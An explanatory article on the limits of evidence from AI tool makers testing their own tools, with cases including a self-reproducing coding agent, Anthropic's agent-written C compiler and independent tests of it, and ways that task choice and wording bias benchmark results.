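# Dogfooding in AI tool research: what self-hosted evaluations can and cannot show

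## What a self-hosted evaluation is

Dogfooding, short for "eating your own dog food", is the practice of using one's own product for one's own work. Software companies took up the word in the late 1980s for a way of catching faults before customers did. Makers of artificial intelligence (AI) tools, in universities as well as companies, now also publish what they saw while using their tools, as evidence that the tools are good. A self-hosted evaluation is a test of that kind: the makers try the tool on their own tasks, and usually they run it and judge the results too. It can be careful and honest and still leave open whether the tool would help anyone who did not build it. (Programmers also call software "self-hosted" when it runs on the user's own servers. The subtitle of *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an AI system for research groups, has the word in that other sense.)

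The phrase "eating your own dog food" probably comes from American television advertisements for Alpo dog food in the 1970s and early 1980s, in which the actor Lorne Greene said he fed it to his own dogs. *Eating Your Own Dog Food* (Harrison, 2006) also gives another story, in which the president of Kal Kan Pet Food ate a can of the product at each annual shareholders' meeting. The software sense began at Microsoft. According to GeekWire, the sales chief Jim Harris liked to ask after presentations whether the dogs would eat the dog food, and Paul Maritz borrowed the image while he was running LAN Manager, a networking product with no customers. The New Republic dates the first recorded use to 1988, when Maritz emailed a colleague that Microsoft would have to eat its own dog food and do the testing itself. An internal server named "dogfood" followed, and the term remained in use.

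### Catching faults and backing claims

Dogfooding works well for catching faults. The software developer Joel Spolsky once took home a version of CityDesk, his company's program for making websites, about three weeks before he expected to ship it. His team had already tried every menu, but when he started building an actual site, he hit bugs within a minute that stopped him completely. But Jeff Atwood, who quotes the story in Coding Horror's *The Difficulty of Dogfooding*, warns that developers are poor stand-ins for ordinary users. Cook (2013) likewise wants people from outside the company to try the product. Maiorano (2026), in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, uses the term "expert blind spots" because someone who knows how a system should behave seldom tests it the way a confused newcomer would.

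Dogfooding is still useful for quality control despite these problems. A crash is a fault no matter who sees it, and a tool's maker has little reason to invent one. The maker's blind spots only mean that some faults remain until customers find them.

Makers' habits of using their own tool do more damage when they offer their experience as evidence for it, because a fault that nobody ran into then counts in the tool's favour. A maker who knows which requests the tool handles badly can avoid them without noticing, and so get a run of successes that a stranger would not. The developer effect is the amount by which makers' results exceed those of independent evaluators.

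### The "assertion" in software engineering

Software engineers worried about this kind of evidence decades before AI coding tools existed. *Experimental models for validating technology* (Zelkowitz and Wallace, 1998) sorted the ways researchers test new software technology into twelve types. One type, "assertion", covers studies whose author developed the technology and is both the experimenter and the subject. Two years earlier, *Experimental Models for Software Diagnosis* (Zelkowitz and Wallace, 1996) had put the developer's message more bluntly as "I tried it, and I like it" in discussing this kind of evidence.

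They granted that the developer knows the technology best and is often the person best able to demonstrate it. They considered not counting assertions as experiments but decided against it, since the developers were doing some validation, if weak. They objected that the developer sets out to show that the new technology is better, when an experiment should find out how two treatments differ, and that the developer also picks the example.

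*Experimental validation in software engineering* (Zelkowitz and Wallace, 1997) surveys 612 papers published in 1985, 1990 and 1995 in a research journal, a magazine for practitioners and a leading conference. Fifty presented no new technology. Of the other 562, 192 (34.2%) relied on assertion. The share was 34.6% in 1985, 37.4% in 1990 and 28.8% in 1995. Another 167 papers contained no experiment, though about a third of those were theoretical. In six journals from other fields, including physics, behaviour therapy and anthropology, 0 to 11% of papers relied on assertion.

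The exact share is uncertain because someone else did most of the sorting. When Zelkowitz and Wallace spot-checked it, the main disagreement was over case studies that had been classed as assertions, so the true figure may be lower. The comparison with other sciences rests on only 137 informally chosen papers. Neither problem seems large enough to account for so wide a gap. Zelkowitz and Wallace also partly excused their field on the grounds that software engineers often build the first device of its kind and have nothing comparable to measure it against, which makers of AI tools could also say.

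The habit then became somewhat less common. Zelkowitz (2008), in *An update to experimental models for validating computer technology*, counted 25 assertions among 159 research papers from 2000 (16%) and 27 among 140 from 2005 (19%). Labels remain unreliable, so a reader has to check who did what in each study. According to *Insights Towards Better Case Study Reporting in Software Engineering* (2024), only half of a small sample of "case studies" clearly deserved the name, and three of the rest were small-scale evaluations.

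### Agents and protocols

The tool under test today is often an AI coding agent. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text and code that writes text in reply to a request. Earlier coding assistants used such models for autocomplete. The model proposed the next few lines, and the programmer accepted or rejected them. An agent takes on a whole task, such as fixing a bug. It reads the files, edits them, runs the program, looks at the output and tries again, perhaps dozens of times, before returning a result. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) points out that programmers using autocomplete checked every change as they worked, whereas an agent's changes get checked only if somebody insists on it.

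A protocol is the procedure for using a tool, made up of the prompts, the steps, the checkpoints, and the moments when a human steps in. In the protocol that Weber and colleagues describe, a person approves a short description of the feature and then a specification, the agent writes tests and code, and the person tries the running program on real data before accepting the change. Another team using the same agent might type one line, accept whatever came back, and get very different results. An evaluation therefore always tests a tool together with a protocol, and in a self-hosted evaluation the makers have usually designed both.

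### Five roles

Every evaluation involves five jobs: building the tool, choosing and wording the tasks, running the tool (the operator's job), scoring the output, and deciding what to publish. The tool's makers can do all five. Zelkowitz and Wallace give the example of a developer who tries a new testing tool on a simple 100-line program to show how easily it finds every error.

Maiorano divides the work of testing a chat agent between language models that play customers with particular goals and a separate model that grades the conversations. An experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is the furthest from self-hosting. METR (2026) paid experienced programmers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

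| Role | Testing tool on 100 lines | Maiorano | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the tool | Maker | Maker | AI companies |
| Choosing and wording tasks | Maker | Maker | Outside programmers |
| Running the tool | Maker | Simulated users of the maker's design | Outside programmers |
| Scoring | Maker | Separate AI model, maker's criteria | Programmers log hours, METR compares |
| Deciding what to publish | Maker | Maker | METR |

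Giving one role to a separate party helps only with that role. Maiorano's separate judge is not grading its own work, but it still applies criteria that the maker set. The pass mark for task success is 80% in the layer of the framework that tests single answers, and Maiorano explains that the system's normal level was already about 92 to 95%. That threshold is sensible for quality control, which is meant to detect when a new version gets worse, but a pass would be weak evidence that the agent is good.

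Publication is the easiest of the five to overlook. If a maker ran four evaluations and wrote up only the best one, readers might not be able to tell from the paper.

### What a result can show

Zelkowitz and Wallace remarked that many so-called experiments in computing amount to an "existence proof" that somebody can use the technique. Such a proof supports a feasibility claim, which is that a tool can do a certain thing at least once under stated conditions. The 100-line test supports a claim of this kind. An effectiveness claim, which is that using the tool gives better results than a stated alternative, needs a different study. For the same testing tool, Zelkowitz and Wallace suggest giving 20 programmers two hours to debug a module, half of them with the tool and half with other techniques. Zelkowitz illustrates the difference with a new programming language, whose designer may show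 that people can write programs in it without showing that it solves any problem that needed solving.

A result of either kind has independent validity if it still holds when people with no stake in the tool choose the tasks, run the tool and score the output. A grand effectiveness claim can fail that test even where a modest feasibility claim passes. An independent study can still be unsound in other ways. METR built none of the tools in its experiment, and its newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more, but METR called the data an unreliable signal of what the tools were doing.

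Researchers usually sort such weaknesses under three headings. One is construct validity, which is whether the measure captures what the claim is about. Some of METR's programmers worked on something else while an agent was busy and then found it hard to say how long the task had taken them, so the hours in the log no longer matched the effort. Asking people about their experience does not solve this problem. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of what AI lets developers at Microsoft do, lists its reliance on stated experience rather than observed performance as a threat to its construct validity.

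A study has internal validity if it can show that the tool, rather than something else in the study, caused the difference. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) compares programmers who had used AI before with programmers who had not. The programmers were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the groups may also differ in skill or attitude, and those differences could explain any contrast between them.

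External validity is the extent to which a result holds in other settings. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* acknowledges that developers at Microsoft may have tools and support that others lack. *WhatsCode* (2025), on an AI coding tool inside WhatsApp, is also limited to a single company. The company chose its uses for the tool partly because they looked technically feasible, which may make AI seem more effective than it would on randomly chosen tasks.

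A tool's makers can bias its evaluation in three ways. If they score the results, they may reward whatever the tool happens to do well. If they also do the comparison work without the tool, they may not try as hard. They also have long experience with the tool, which new users lack.

### Why makers so often test their own AI tools

Coding tools suit dogfooding unusually well. Atwood worries that developers don't represent typical users, but he acknowledges that this is mostly not a problem when the product is for developers. People who build a coding agent write code all day, so they already have suitable tasks and don't need anyone's permission to use them.

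Speed matters more, because AI has made building much faster but, as Weber and colleagues point out, a builder who needs someone else's evaluation still waits as long for it as before. A co-author of *When Code Gets Cheap* built the first version of an exam-grading system in three working days and was for a time its only user. The pilot that takes the system to several university courses runs from September 2026 to March 2027.

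In-house tests have become cheap too. Anthropic's Claude Opus and Munin itself helped write the evaluation suite in *MuninAI*. Maiorano puts a full round with simulated users at $0.17, which a small team can afford every night, and estimates that human evaluation would cost 6,272 times as much, or a little over $1,000.

Outside programmers have become harder to recruit. METR's experiment, which began in August 2025 and was reported the following February, included 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. A growing share of programmers did not want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed were withholding some tasks from the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150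 an hour, which probably made the problem worse, but it mainly blames programmers' rising expectations of AI and expects the problem to grow as the tools improve.

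## Deciding which claims the evidence can carry

A team that cannot find outsiders to test its tool can still publish accurate findings if it claims only what its evidence supports. The table lists several claims between "it worked once" and "it will help strangers with work that nobody has tried yet", ordered from the easiest to support to the hardest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can self-hosted use supply it? |
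|---|---|---|
| It ran once | One documented run, with its conditions, all human help and a stated test of success | Yes |
| It runs repeatedly for us | A count of every attempt on a fixed set of tasks or over a fixed period, failures included | Yes, if the makers log everything |
| It beats an alternative for us | Comparable tasks done both ways, with real effort put into the alternative | Yes, but makers can easily bias the comparison |
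| It beats an alternative for others | The same comparison with outside operators on their own tasks | No |
| It will do so on new kinds of task | Outside comparisons on several kinds of task, some of them chosen after the tool was finished | No |

More evidence of the same kind does not support claims further down the table. A hundred logged successes show that a tool works repeatedly for its makers, but not whether they would have finished sooner without it, because nobody did the work without it. A proper comparison would show whether the tool helps its makers, but not how much of the benefit comes from their own knowledge of the tool. Another year of use by the same people would not show that either.

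The order is also not strictly logical. A tool could help newcomers a great deal and do nothing for its makers, who already know their own code. Such cases are probably uncommon, but a maker who suspects one should test the tool with newcomers. Nobody can test every new kind of task in advance, so a claim about new kinds of task always rests partly on an argument about why the tool works.

### One case can prove that something is possible

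A feasibility claim is that something can be done at least once, so one real case is enough to prove it, and failures elsewhere don't refute it. It needs no large sample, random assignment or baseline. An effectiveness claim usually concerns an average difference, which a single case cannot establish.

The one case has to be real, so readers need documentation of what counted as success, who checked, which version of the tool ran and what people did by hand. If an engineer spent an hour repairing the agent's work and the report left that out, readers would wrongly conclude that the agent had built it alone.

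Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, provides an almost pure example. He had a language model write a 926-word specification for a coding agent, covering its interface, its working loop, and its behaviour in long conversations and after errors. He then asked Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, to implement the specification in a single Python file. The program it wrote worked without manual edits. When he gave this new agent the same specification and instruction, it wrote a second agent. He checked both programs against the specification by hand and found that they met it.

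Compiler writers call a compiler "self-hosting" once it can compile itself, which is a third meaning of the word, and Monperrus compares his result with the self-hosting Lisp compiler that Hart and Levin built at MIT in 1962. If *s* is the specification and F(*s*, *a*) is the program that agent *a* writes from it, then:

agent₀ = F(*s*, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(*s*, agent₀)

The experiment proves that when one agent writes another from a specification of fewer than a thousand words, the second can write a working agent from the same specification. This was not obvious beforehand, and Monperrus says that earlier or smaller models fail, producing programs that are invalid or behave wrongly. He also published the specification and the generated code, so sceptics can inspect them or repeat the experiment.

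Monperrus does not report the number of attempts. One success is enough to support the existence claim, but a team that wanted to depend on the technique would need to know how often it works. He also does not name the language model used in the second build. An agent of this kind is a fairly short program that passes text to and from a language model, and this one has a command-line option for choosing the model. Most of the skill in the second build therefore probably came from that unidentified model.

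The specification also describes how an agent should behave, not how well it should program. The paper reports one programming task for the first agent, writing the second, and none for the second, so it doesn't show whether either could fix a bug in a large codebase. Monperrus calls the agent a fixed point, meaning that it reproduces itself, but the chain stops after one reproduction. A small fault in the second agent might have shown up only when it tried to write a third.

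Monperrus states some of these limits himself. He calls the specification simple and leaves open whether the technique would work with one of 10,000 or 100,000 words. However, he takes some encouragement from Attractor, a project by the company StrongDM with a specification of about 34,900 words.

He recommends that teams review specifications instead of auditing generated code line by line. The advice may be good, but the two successful builds are not evidence that reviewing specifications works better, because nobody in the experiment audited the code line by line.

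### A compiler that outsiders could test

Anthropic published a much larger demonstration in February 2026. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a bootable Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, for three processor families. It also passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

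Carlini left the agents to write the code, but he put substantial work into testing it. He found test suites, wrote programs to check the output, watched for recurring mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. He solved this by having GCC, the established open-source compiler, compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler handle the rest, so that each agent could look for bugs in a different part. The demonstration therefore shows that agents could write such a compiler inside an expert's test harness, with a finished compiler to compare against. It does not show what they would have produced if given only the instruction "write a C compiler" and no further help.

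Carlini openly reports the compiler's defects. It calls GCC for some 16-bit code that x86 machines need to start up. Its own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so the demonstration video used GCC's. It could not build every project, and he says its code was less efficient than the code GCC produces with all optimisation switched off. He tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

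The compiler had built an operating system kernel on its makers' machines. But according to *CCC vs GCC* (2026), a set of tests on a personal blog, someone reported within hours of the code's release that the example in the project's own instructions did not compile on a fresh installation of Fedora or Ubuntu, two common versions of Linux. The example was "hello world", usually the first program taught in programming courses, and it failed because the compiler looked in the wrong places for two standard files.

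In the blog's own attempt to build the Linux kernel, all 2,844 C files compiled without an error, but the linker, which joins the compiled files together, stopped with about 40,784 errors. This does not refute Carlini's claim that the compiler can build Linux, since a failure in someone else's setup doesn't show that it failed in Carlini's. But a reader who took the claim to mean that the compiler would build Linux for them would have been disappointed.

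The compiler's speed varied so much between programs that any one of these tests on its own would have given a misleading picture of it. With the database SQLite, the blog's test gave correct results but took 2 hours and 6 minutes, against 10.3 seconds for unoptimised GCC, making it 737 times slower. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* tested a program that simulates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, and found the compiled code correct and 12% faster than unoptimised GCC's. Carlini's own verdict on speed was too harsh for that program. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* is satirical but contains real measurements. Eight programs from a standard benchmark lost more than 70% of their performance on average compared with GCC, and one of them crashed consistently on an Arm processor.

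Two experts disagreed, in effect, about whether the compiler could handle programs unlike those used to develop it. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who had built the C compiler Clang, reviewed the source code. He called the work a milestone and "a competent textbook implementation", but he thought several design choices were aimed at passing tests and expected it not to generalise well beyond its test suite.

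Regehr (2026) tested something close to that prediction. His research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs to find compiler bugs. Someone had already found that the new compiler silently produced wrong results for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr reduced each failure he found to a small example and had OpenAI's Codex fix the bug. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 tests with each tool found no more wrong results.

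Lattner was right about the compiler that Anthropic released, but 11 repairs were enough to make it look correct on the part of C that these two tools cover. As Regehr points out, it could easily have been so specialised to its original tests that no modest set of repairs would have helped. The clean result applies only to the repaired version, and Regehr still thinks that people who work on production compilers would not find it even a useful prototype.

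All of these outsiders tested the compiler, but none of them reran the agents that wrote it. Their findings concern the quality of one product and do not show whether another team would get a comparable compiler from the same agents, or whether the agents would do as well on software with fewer precedents. Both Lattner and Regehr note that the model had learned from existing compilers. Carlini presents the project as a test of what models "can just barely achieve", which reads as a claim about feasibility. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not build any large real project.

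### Why makers' failures are better evidence than their successes

For someone deciding whether to use the compiler, Carlini's list of defects was a better guide than his success with Linux. This is common, because a report should change a reader's mind only to the extent that it would be more likely to appear if the claim were true than if it were false.

The following numbers are invented to show the reasoning. Imagine 1,000 AI tools, of which 300 help people who did not build them, so that a reader who knows nothing else about a tool gives it a 30% chance of helping. Makers of a helpful tool report success 95% of the time. Makers of an unhelpful one report success 80% of the time, because they choose tasks that suit it and know how to steer it. That gives 285 success reports for helpful tools and 560 for unhelpful ones. A reader who sees a success report should now put the chance that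 the tool helps outsiders at 285 out of 845, or about 34%:

P(helps | success) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.34

Reports of failure are rarer and more informative than reports of success. They come from the makers of 15 helpful tools and 140 unhelpful ones, so a reported failure lowers the chance that a tool is helpful to 15 out of 155, or about 10%.

Now suppose that outsiders run a trial that comes out positive for 80% of helpful tools and 10% of unhelpful ones. A positive result raises the probability that the tool helps from 30% to about 77%. Suppose a feasibility claim also starts at 30%. The tool's makers would report success with 95% probability if the tool can do the task, but with only 1% probability if it can't, because they would have to fake the result or badly misjudge it.

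| Invented case, starting from 30% | Chance of this report if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers report that the tool helps | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| Makers report that it does not help | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| An independent trial finds that it helps | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| Makers report that it did a certain thing once | 95% | 1% | 98% |

The makers are the same and equally honest in both cases, but a reader's confidence rises by 4 percentage points on one claim and by 68 on the other. The difference comes from how easily a success could have occurred if the claim were false.

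Each additional success story from a tool's makers adds little evidence. With these numbers, ten separate teams of makers would all have to report success with the same tool before a reader's confidence in it reached about 70%, still lower than after a single positive independent trial. That figure also assumes that the ten reports are independent of each other. Ten reports from one team, with the same habits and favourite tasks, are much weaker evidence.

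A failure reported by a tool's makers is almost as informative as one found by outsiders. A negative result from the independent trial would lower the 30% to about 9%, while the makers' own report of failure would lower it to 10%. So a team that publishes only its successes withholds the reports readers would have learned most from.

Makers can also strengthen the evidence from a success by choosing a test that an unhelpful tool would probably fail. If only 40% of the unhelpful tools passed, instead of 80%, a reported success would raise the 30% to about 50%. A success would still not be proof, but this improvement needs no outside participants.

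The calculation assumes the makers tested a version of the tool worth testing. A failure in the first week may be due to a rough prototype rather than a bad idea.

### The case for self-use as research

Researchers in human–computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, have argued over self-testing for decades, and some of them defend it. In 2008, Greenberg and Buxton argued that usability testing by rote, especially early in a design, can kill good ideas. Users find the many rough edges in a radical prototype, and the team drops an idea that might have worked once someone had smoothed them out. Greenberg and Buxton wanted the method to fit the question, but they did not excuse designers from testing with other people. They also warned that a trial in a situation picked to suit the design shows only that one favourable situation exists.

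Neustaedter and Sengers made a more positive case for self-use in 2012. They used the term autobiographical design for design research that draws on long and genuine use of a system by the people who build it. Lucero, Desjardins and Neustaedter (2021) report in *Longitudinal First-Person HCI Research Methods* that interviews with 11 established HCI researchers had shown that the practice was common, but that few people wrote about it because it clashed with accepted research methods.

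In one self-use project, Neustaedter and a student built Moments, a camera that recorded all the time in his family's kitchen, with a tablet for replaying the video. The family of five lived with it for about two years. Lucero and colleagues point out that researchers would find it very hard to get outside families to use a system for that long and in such depth. After twenty months, Neustaedter had a doctoral student interview each family member because he wanted someone else to draw out what the experience had been like.

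Most dogfooding reports could not meet the conditions for autobiographical design. Desjardins and Ball (2018), in *Revealing Tensions in Autobiographical Design in HCI*, list five: a genuine need for the system, a system that really works, quick changes in response to use, careful records and long-term use. Two weeks with a new coding agent on tasks chosen for the write-up would meet perhaps two of them. Desjardins and Ball also found that a "genuine need" is hard to define. One designer, who had built a window-like display of a live city skyline for his home, said it came from a mixture of curiosity, technical possibility and imagination. Engineers who use their own AI agent presumably have mixed motives too, and a candid report would mention them.

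Neustaedter and Sengers accepted that self-use does not show how well a design would suit people unlike its makers. They learned a good deal about living with a constant camera from two years of Moments, but the household that used it included its designer.

A third defence concerns toolkits, which are sets of components that other people use to build software. No study could cover everything people might build with one. In 2018 Ledo and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on toolkits and recognised demonstration, in which the makers build examples, as one of four ways to evaluate them. The other three were studies of people using the toolkit, measurements of its technical performance, and checks against established design principles. Ledo and colleagues made much the same distinction as the table above, in that demonstrations show what someone can build with a toolkit but only a study of use shows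 who can build it.

AI coding agents resemble toolkits in this respect, so Carlini's compiler is legitimate research as a demonstration. None of these arguments support a maker's claim that customers will save time. In its guide to product research, Kromatic recommends treating dogfooding results as "generative and not evaluative", which means using them to find ideas but not to judge the product.

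### Wording the claim

Even when a team knows what its evidence supports, the temptation to claim more in the write-up is strong. *IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) is a good example of restraint. It presents an eight-phase procedure for writing software with AI, in which the model alternates between building a design and looking for flaws in it. The model can request to move to the next phase, but a separate program decides whether it does.

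Moreira developed the method on projects at INDT, an industrial research institute in Manaus, Brazil, and on smaller projects chosen for variety. There were no comparison projects without the method, and the person who proposed it also judged it. Moreira concludes that the project evidence establishes "applicability, not effectiveness". In the table's terms, this evidence shows that the method runs repeatedly for its makers.

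Wherever a reader might mistake the basis of a claim, Moreira marks it with one of four letters:

- L, for literature, means that the claim follows from published work, which the text cites.
- D, for design decision, means that Moreira chose to do it this way and gives reasons. Another designer could choose differently.
- O, for field observation, means that Moreira or other users remember seeing a pattern in projects. Nobody timed or tabulated it.
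- H, for hypothesis, means that nobody has tested the claim. Moreira words it so that a result could refute it.

The division between O and H is the most useful, because recollections are easily mistaken for findings. Moreira gives no letter to figures from the software's own logs and explains their limits in the text instead. One of these figures corrected an earlier version of the document, which had put the method's overhead at 15–25%. In the logs, design took a median of 44.6% of elapsed time in projects finished in a single session. Moreira points out that this isn't the overhead either, because overhead is the extra time compared with working without the method, and there was nothing to compare with.

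Moreira is equally careful about popularity. People outside INDT have installed the software, and the paper calls this "evidence of reach, not of benefit". Nine hypotheses remain open, even after a pre-registered experiment on one component of the method. One is that the procedure takes longer than prompting a model directly but saves enough later rework to make up for it. Another is that its benefit will shrink when people other than its author measure it, which would be a developer effect in Moreira's own work.

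Moreira may be too strict in holding that a maker's informal observation, without measurement or comparison, "is not evidence of effectiveness at all". In the invented example above, a maker's success did count as evidence, though it made a difference of only 4 percentage points. Moreira's rule would be exactly right if useless methods left their makers with good impressions as often as useful ones do. That is plausible when makers rely on memory without records, and the rule errs on the side of caution when used as a guide for writing.

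The letters have a weakness of their own, which is that they do not make a claim any smaller. Moreira's central thesis reads: "The quality of AI-assisted software is determined by the process, not the tool." A very similar thesis elsewhere in the paper has the letter D, yet it is a statement about causes in the world that could turn out to be false, and Moreira duly lists a testable form of it among the hypotheses. Readers who remember the sentence will probably forget the letter. A version that the evidence supports would be:

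> We designed this method on the assumption that the development process affects software quality more than the choice of AI tool does. We have used the method on a range of projects, mostly with one operator and one model, and have not tested the assumption.

The present tense often gives an overclaim away. "The tool does this" is a promise to the next user, while "the tool did this" is a report, and a report invites the writer to add who ran it, with what and how often. Monperrus writes of his agent that "the implementation is, in principle, regenerable at any time". The words "in principle" soften this, but "at any time" promises a reliability that he did not measure. With the real number of attempts in place of N, his experiment would support this:

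> In one of N attempts, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 wrote a working agent from our 926-word specification, and that agent wrote another. The author checked both by hand. We have not tried longer specifications.

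## Checking how the tasks were chosen and worded

If a tool's makers report that it completed 45 of 50 tasks, they probably also chose the 50 tasks and wrote the request for each one. Readers can often tell whether those choices favoured the tool from evidence in the paper or in the project's repository, which stores its files and the history of changes to them.

### How tasks come to fit a tool

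Developers may test a tool on the same tasks they built it to solve. For example, a team might try its agent on 20 tasks, fix what went wrong and try again until the agent can do most of them. The final score is then a poor guide to how the agent will do on new tasks.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) found signs of this among coding agents. SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, built from bug reports and feature requests on the code-sharing site GitHub. With identical settings, an agent solved 43.2% of tasks on SWE-bench but less than half that share of newly collected ones. The new tasks may have been harder. But among the new tasks, the best agent solved 23.0% of those from software projects used in SWE-bench and only 18.9% of those from other projects, although the other projects were generally simpler. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026)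 cites a related finding by Shibaev and colleagues that optimising on one coding benchmark brought only limited gains on others.

In a repository, the signs that a tool was tuned to its test tasks are task names in the tool's prompts and changes to the tool that mention a particular task. A reader should ask when the makers stopped changing the tool and how it did on tasks they picked after that date.

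Expectations about the tool also affect which tasks people put forward. One programmer in METR's experiment admitted to being "heavily biased" in sampling issues, and avoided any that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. A participant in METR's earlier study wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that neat, well-defined tasks felt suitable for the study and large, open-ended ones did not. These programmers were avoiding work they might have had to do without AI, whereas a tool's makers have a reason to avoid tasks the tool will probably fail at.

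The usual sign of selective task choice is a sample with no stated source, such as "25 representative tasks" from a project with 400 open issues. To check the selection, a reader needs the full list, the rule for choosing from it, and the reason for each exclusion. A rule such as "the first 30 issues posted after 1 March" leaves the tool's makers little choice. METR is considering giving every participant a fixed task, which would move the choice from participants to whoever sets the task.

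Makers can also split a large job into pieces that the tool can manage, and whoever splits it does some of the design work. Suppose the tool completes 90% of its pieces and a new feature takes five pieces. If failures are independent, the tool will complete all five pieces for only 59% of features (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Both percentages accurately describe the same work, but a customer who wants whole features needs the lower one.

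Splitting a task into smaller requests does not always help the tool. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) had a language model split each of 700 benchmark tasks into successive requests. Costs roughly doubled for the four models they tested, with no consistent change in success. But their splitter had to keep every requirement and add none, while a tool's makers can choose pieces that suit it. A reader may be able to spot such splitting if all the tasks are about the same small size, or if people prepared the code between requests. The makers should be able to supply the original job, the time they spent dividing it, and the success rate for whole jobs.

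Wording is harder to judge from a paper, because many papers describe their tasks without printing the requests. The reader needs the exact text of each request and needs to know whether its writer had already seen the tool fail on an earlier version of it. If the repository contains the requests, long and orderly ones with a history of revisions suggest that somebody adjusted them until they worked.

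Teams can also leave failed runs out of their results by calling them "pilots". Every team needs trial runs to get its equipment working, and it can reasonably exclude them if it decided beforehand when the trials would end. The problem is calling a run a pilot after seeing its result. Signs of this include run numbers that start at 14, logs older than the stated start date, and a bill from the model's supplier that is too large for the reported runs. Reporting the total number of runs and the date the pilot phase ended settles most of these doubts.

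### Rivals' methods on each other's tests

The choice of test can change the verdict on a method, even when the researchers are careful. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) showed this for methods of analysing biological data in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*. For each of two tasks, they took two methods built for that task and reproduced the results that each method's developers had published. They then tested each method using the study design (the data sets, competing methods and criteria for judging them) that the other method's developers had used.

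The first task was to sort cancer patients into groups with different biology or prospects, and the methods were PINSPlus and NEMO. The second was to find genes that are more active under one condition than another in simulated data, and the methods were SFMEB and MBCdeg.

| Method | On its own makers' design | On the rival's design |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Clearly the best of four methods | Fourth and sixth of eight on two criteria, among the worst three on another |
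| NEMO | Best overall | Still the best |
| SFMEB | First in 13 of 15 settings | Last in 17 of 24 settings, clearly first in 5 |
| MBCdeg | Good in most settings, with some outright failures | Last in 10 of 15 settings, second in 4 |

Three of the four methods did worse on the rival's design. To find out why, Nießl and colleagues swapped the data sets, competitors and criteria separately. Swapping the data sets made the largest difference for both jobs.

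This was surprising for the cancer methods, because both teams had taken the same kinds of data from the same public archive. PINSPlus's tests covered 34 cancer types, including all ten in NEMO's tests. On the data its own team had prepared, PINSPlus found groups with significantly different survival for nine of those ten cancers. On the data NEMO's team had prepared, it was among the worst methods by that measure. Nießl and colleagues attribute the change mainly to differences in how the two teams had cleaned and filtered the data. For a coding tool, this suggests that knowing which project the tasks came from is not enough, since two teams could prepare the same issues differently and reach different verdicts.

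NEMO was the one method that held up. Its makers had evaluated it using the design of a benchmark study they had published earlier and intended to be neutral. Nießl and colleagues consider it especially unlikely that anyone had tailored that design to NEMO. This single case is consistent with the idea that borrowing a design prevents the problem, but it doesn't prove it.

The drop may have causes other than inflated original results. Nießl and colleagues point out that they were not experts in any of the methods, and that the makers might have chosen better settings for the new data. PINSPlus's makers, for instance, might have rescaled the data first. The tests may also have fallen outside a method's intended use or missed its particular strengths. SFMEB works without a correction step that most of its competitors need and can get wrong, but its rival's simulations did not make that step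 difficult. NEMO can handle patients with missing measurements, but PINSPlus cannot, so the design used to test PINSPlus included no such patients.

These explanations may excuse the makers, but they are less reassuring for users, who are seldom experts in the method either and may have data unlike the makers'. The experiment covered only four methods, each on one new design, and Nießl and colleagues say it does not show whether any of the four is good or bad in general. They chose papers whose code was public and still ran, and found few such papers. If makers who publish working code are more careful than average, the typical drop could be larger.

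One suggestion is that makers test a finished method on a design from someone else's earlier study. For a coding agent, that could mean running it once on a competitor's published tasks before deciding what to say about it.

### The same task in different words

Researchers have tested the effect of wording more directly by keeping a programming task the same and changing the request. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) first compared 718 opening requests from real sessions with coding agents against 1,229 tasks from two versions of SWE-bench. In 88% of the real requests, the user stated the problem and added little or no context, while only 7% of the benchmark tasks were that sparse. Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 of the tasks to match the real requests in content and style. They point out that an earlier experiment, *Saving SWE-Bench*, had changed several features of each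 request at once, so it was hard to tell which one mattered.

Three other experiments from 2026 withheld information more aggressively:

- Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, removed between one and three kinds of detail from each issue, such as error messages or the expected behaviour.
- Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, began with a vague request. A language model playing the user then inspected the agent's work and revealed the remaining requirements bit by bit.
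- Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, planted three to five gaps, ambiguities or contradictions in each task and gave the agent a way to ask about them.

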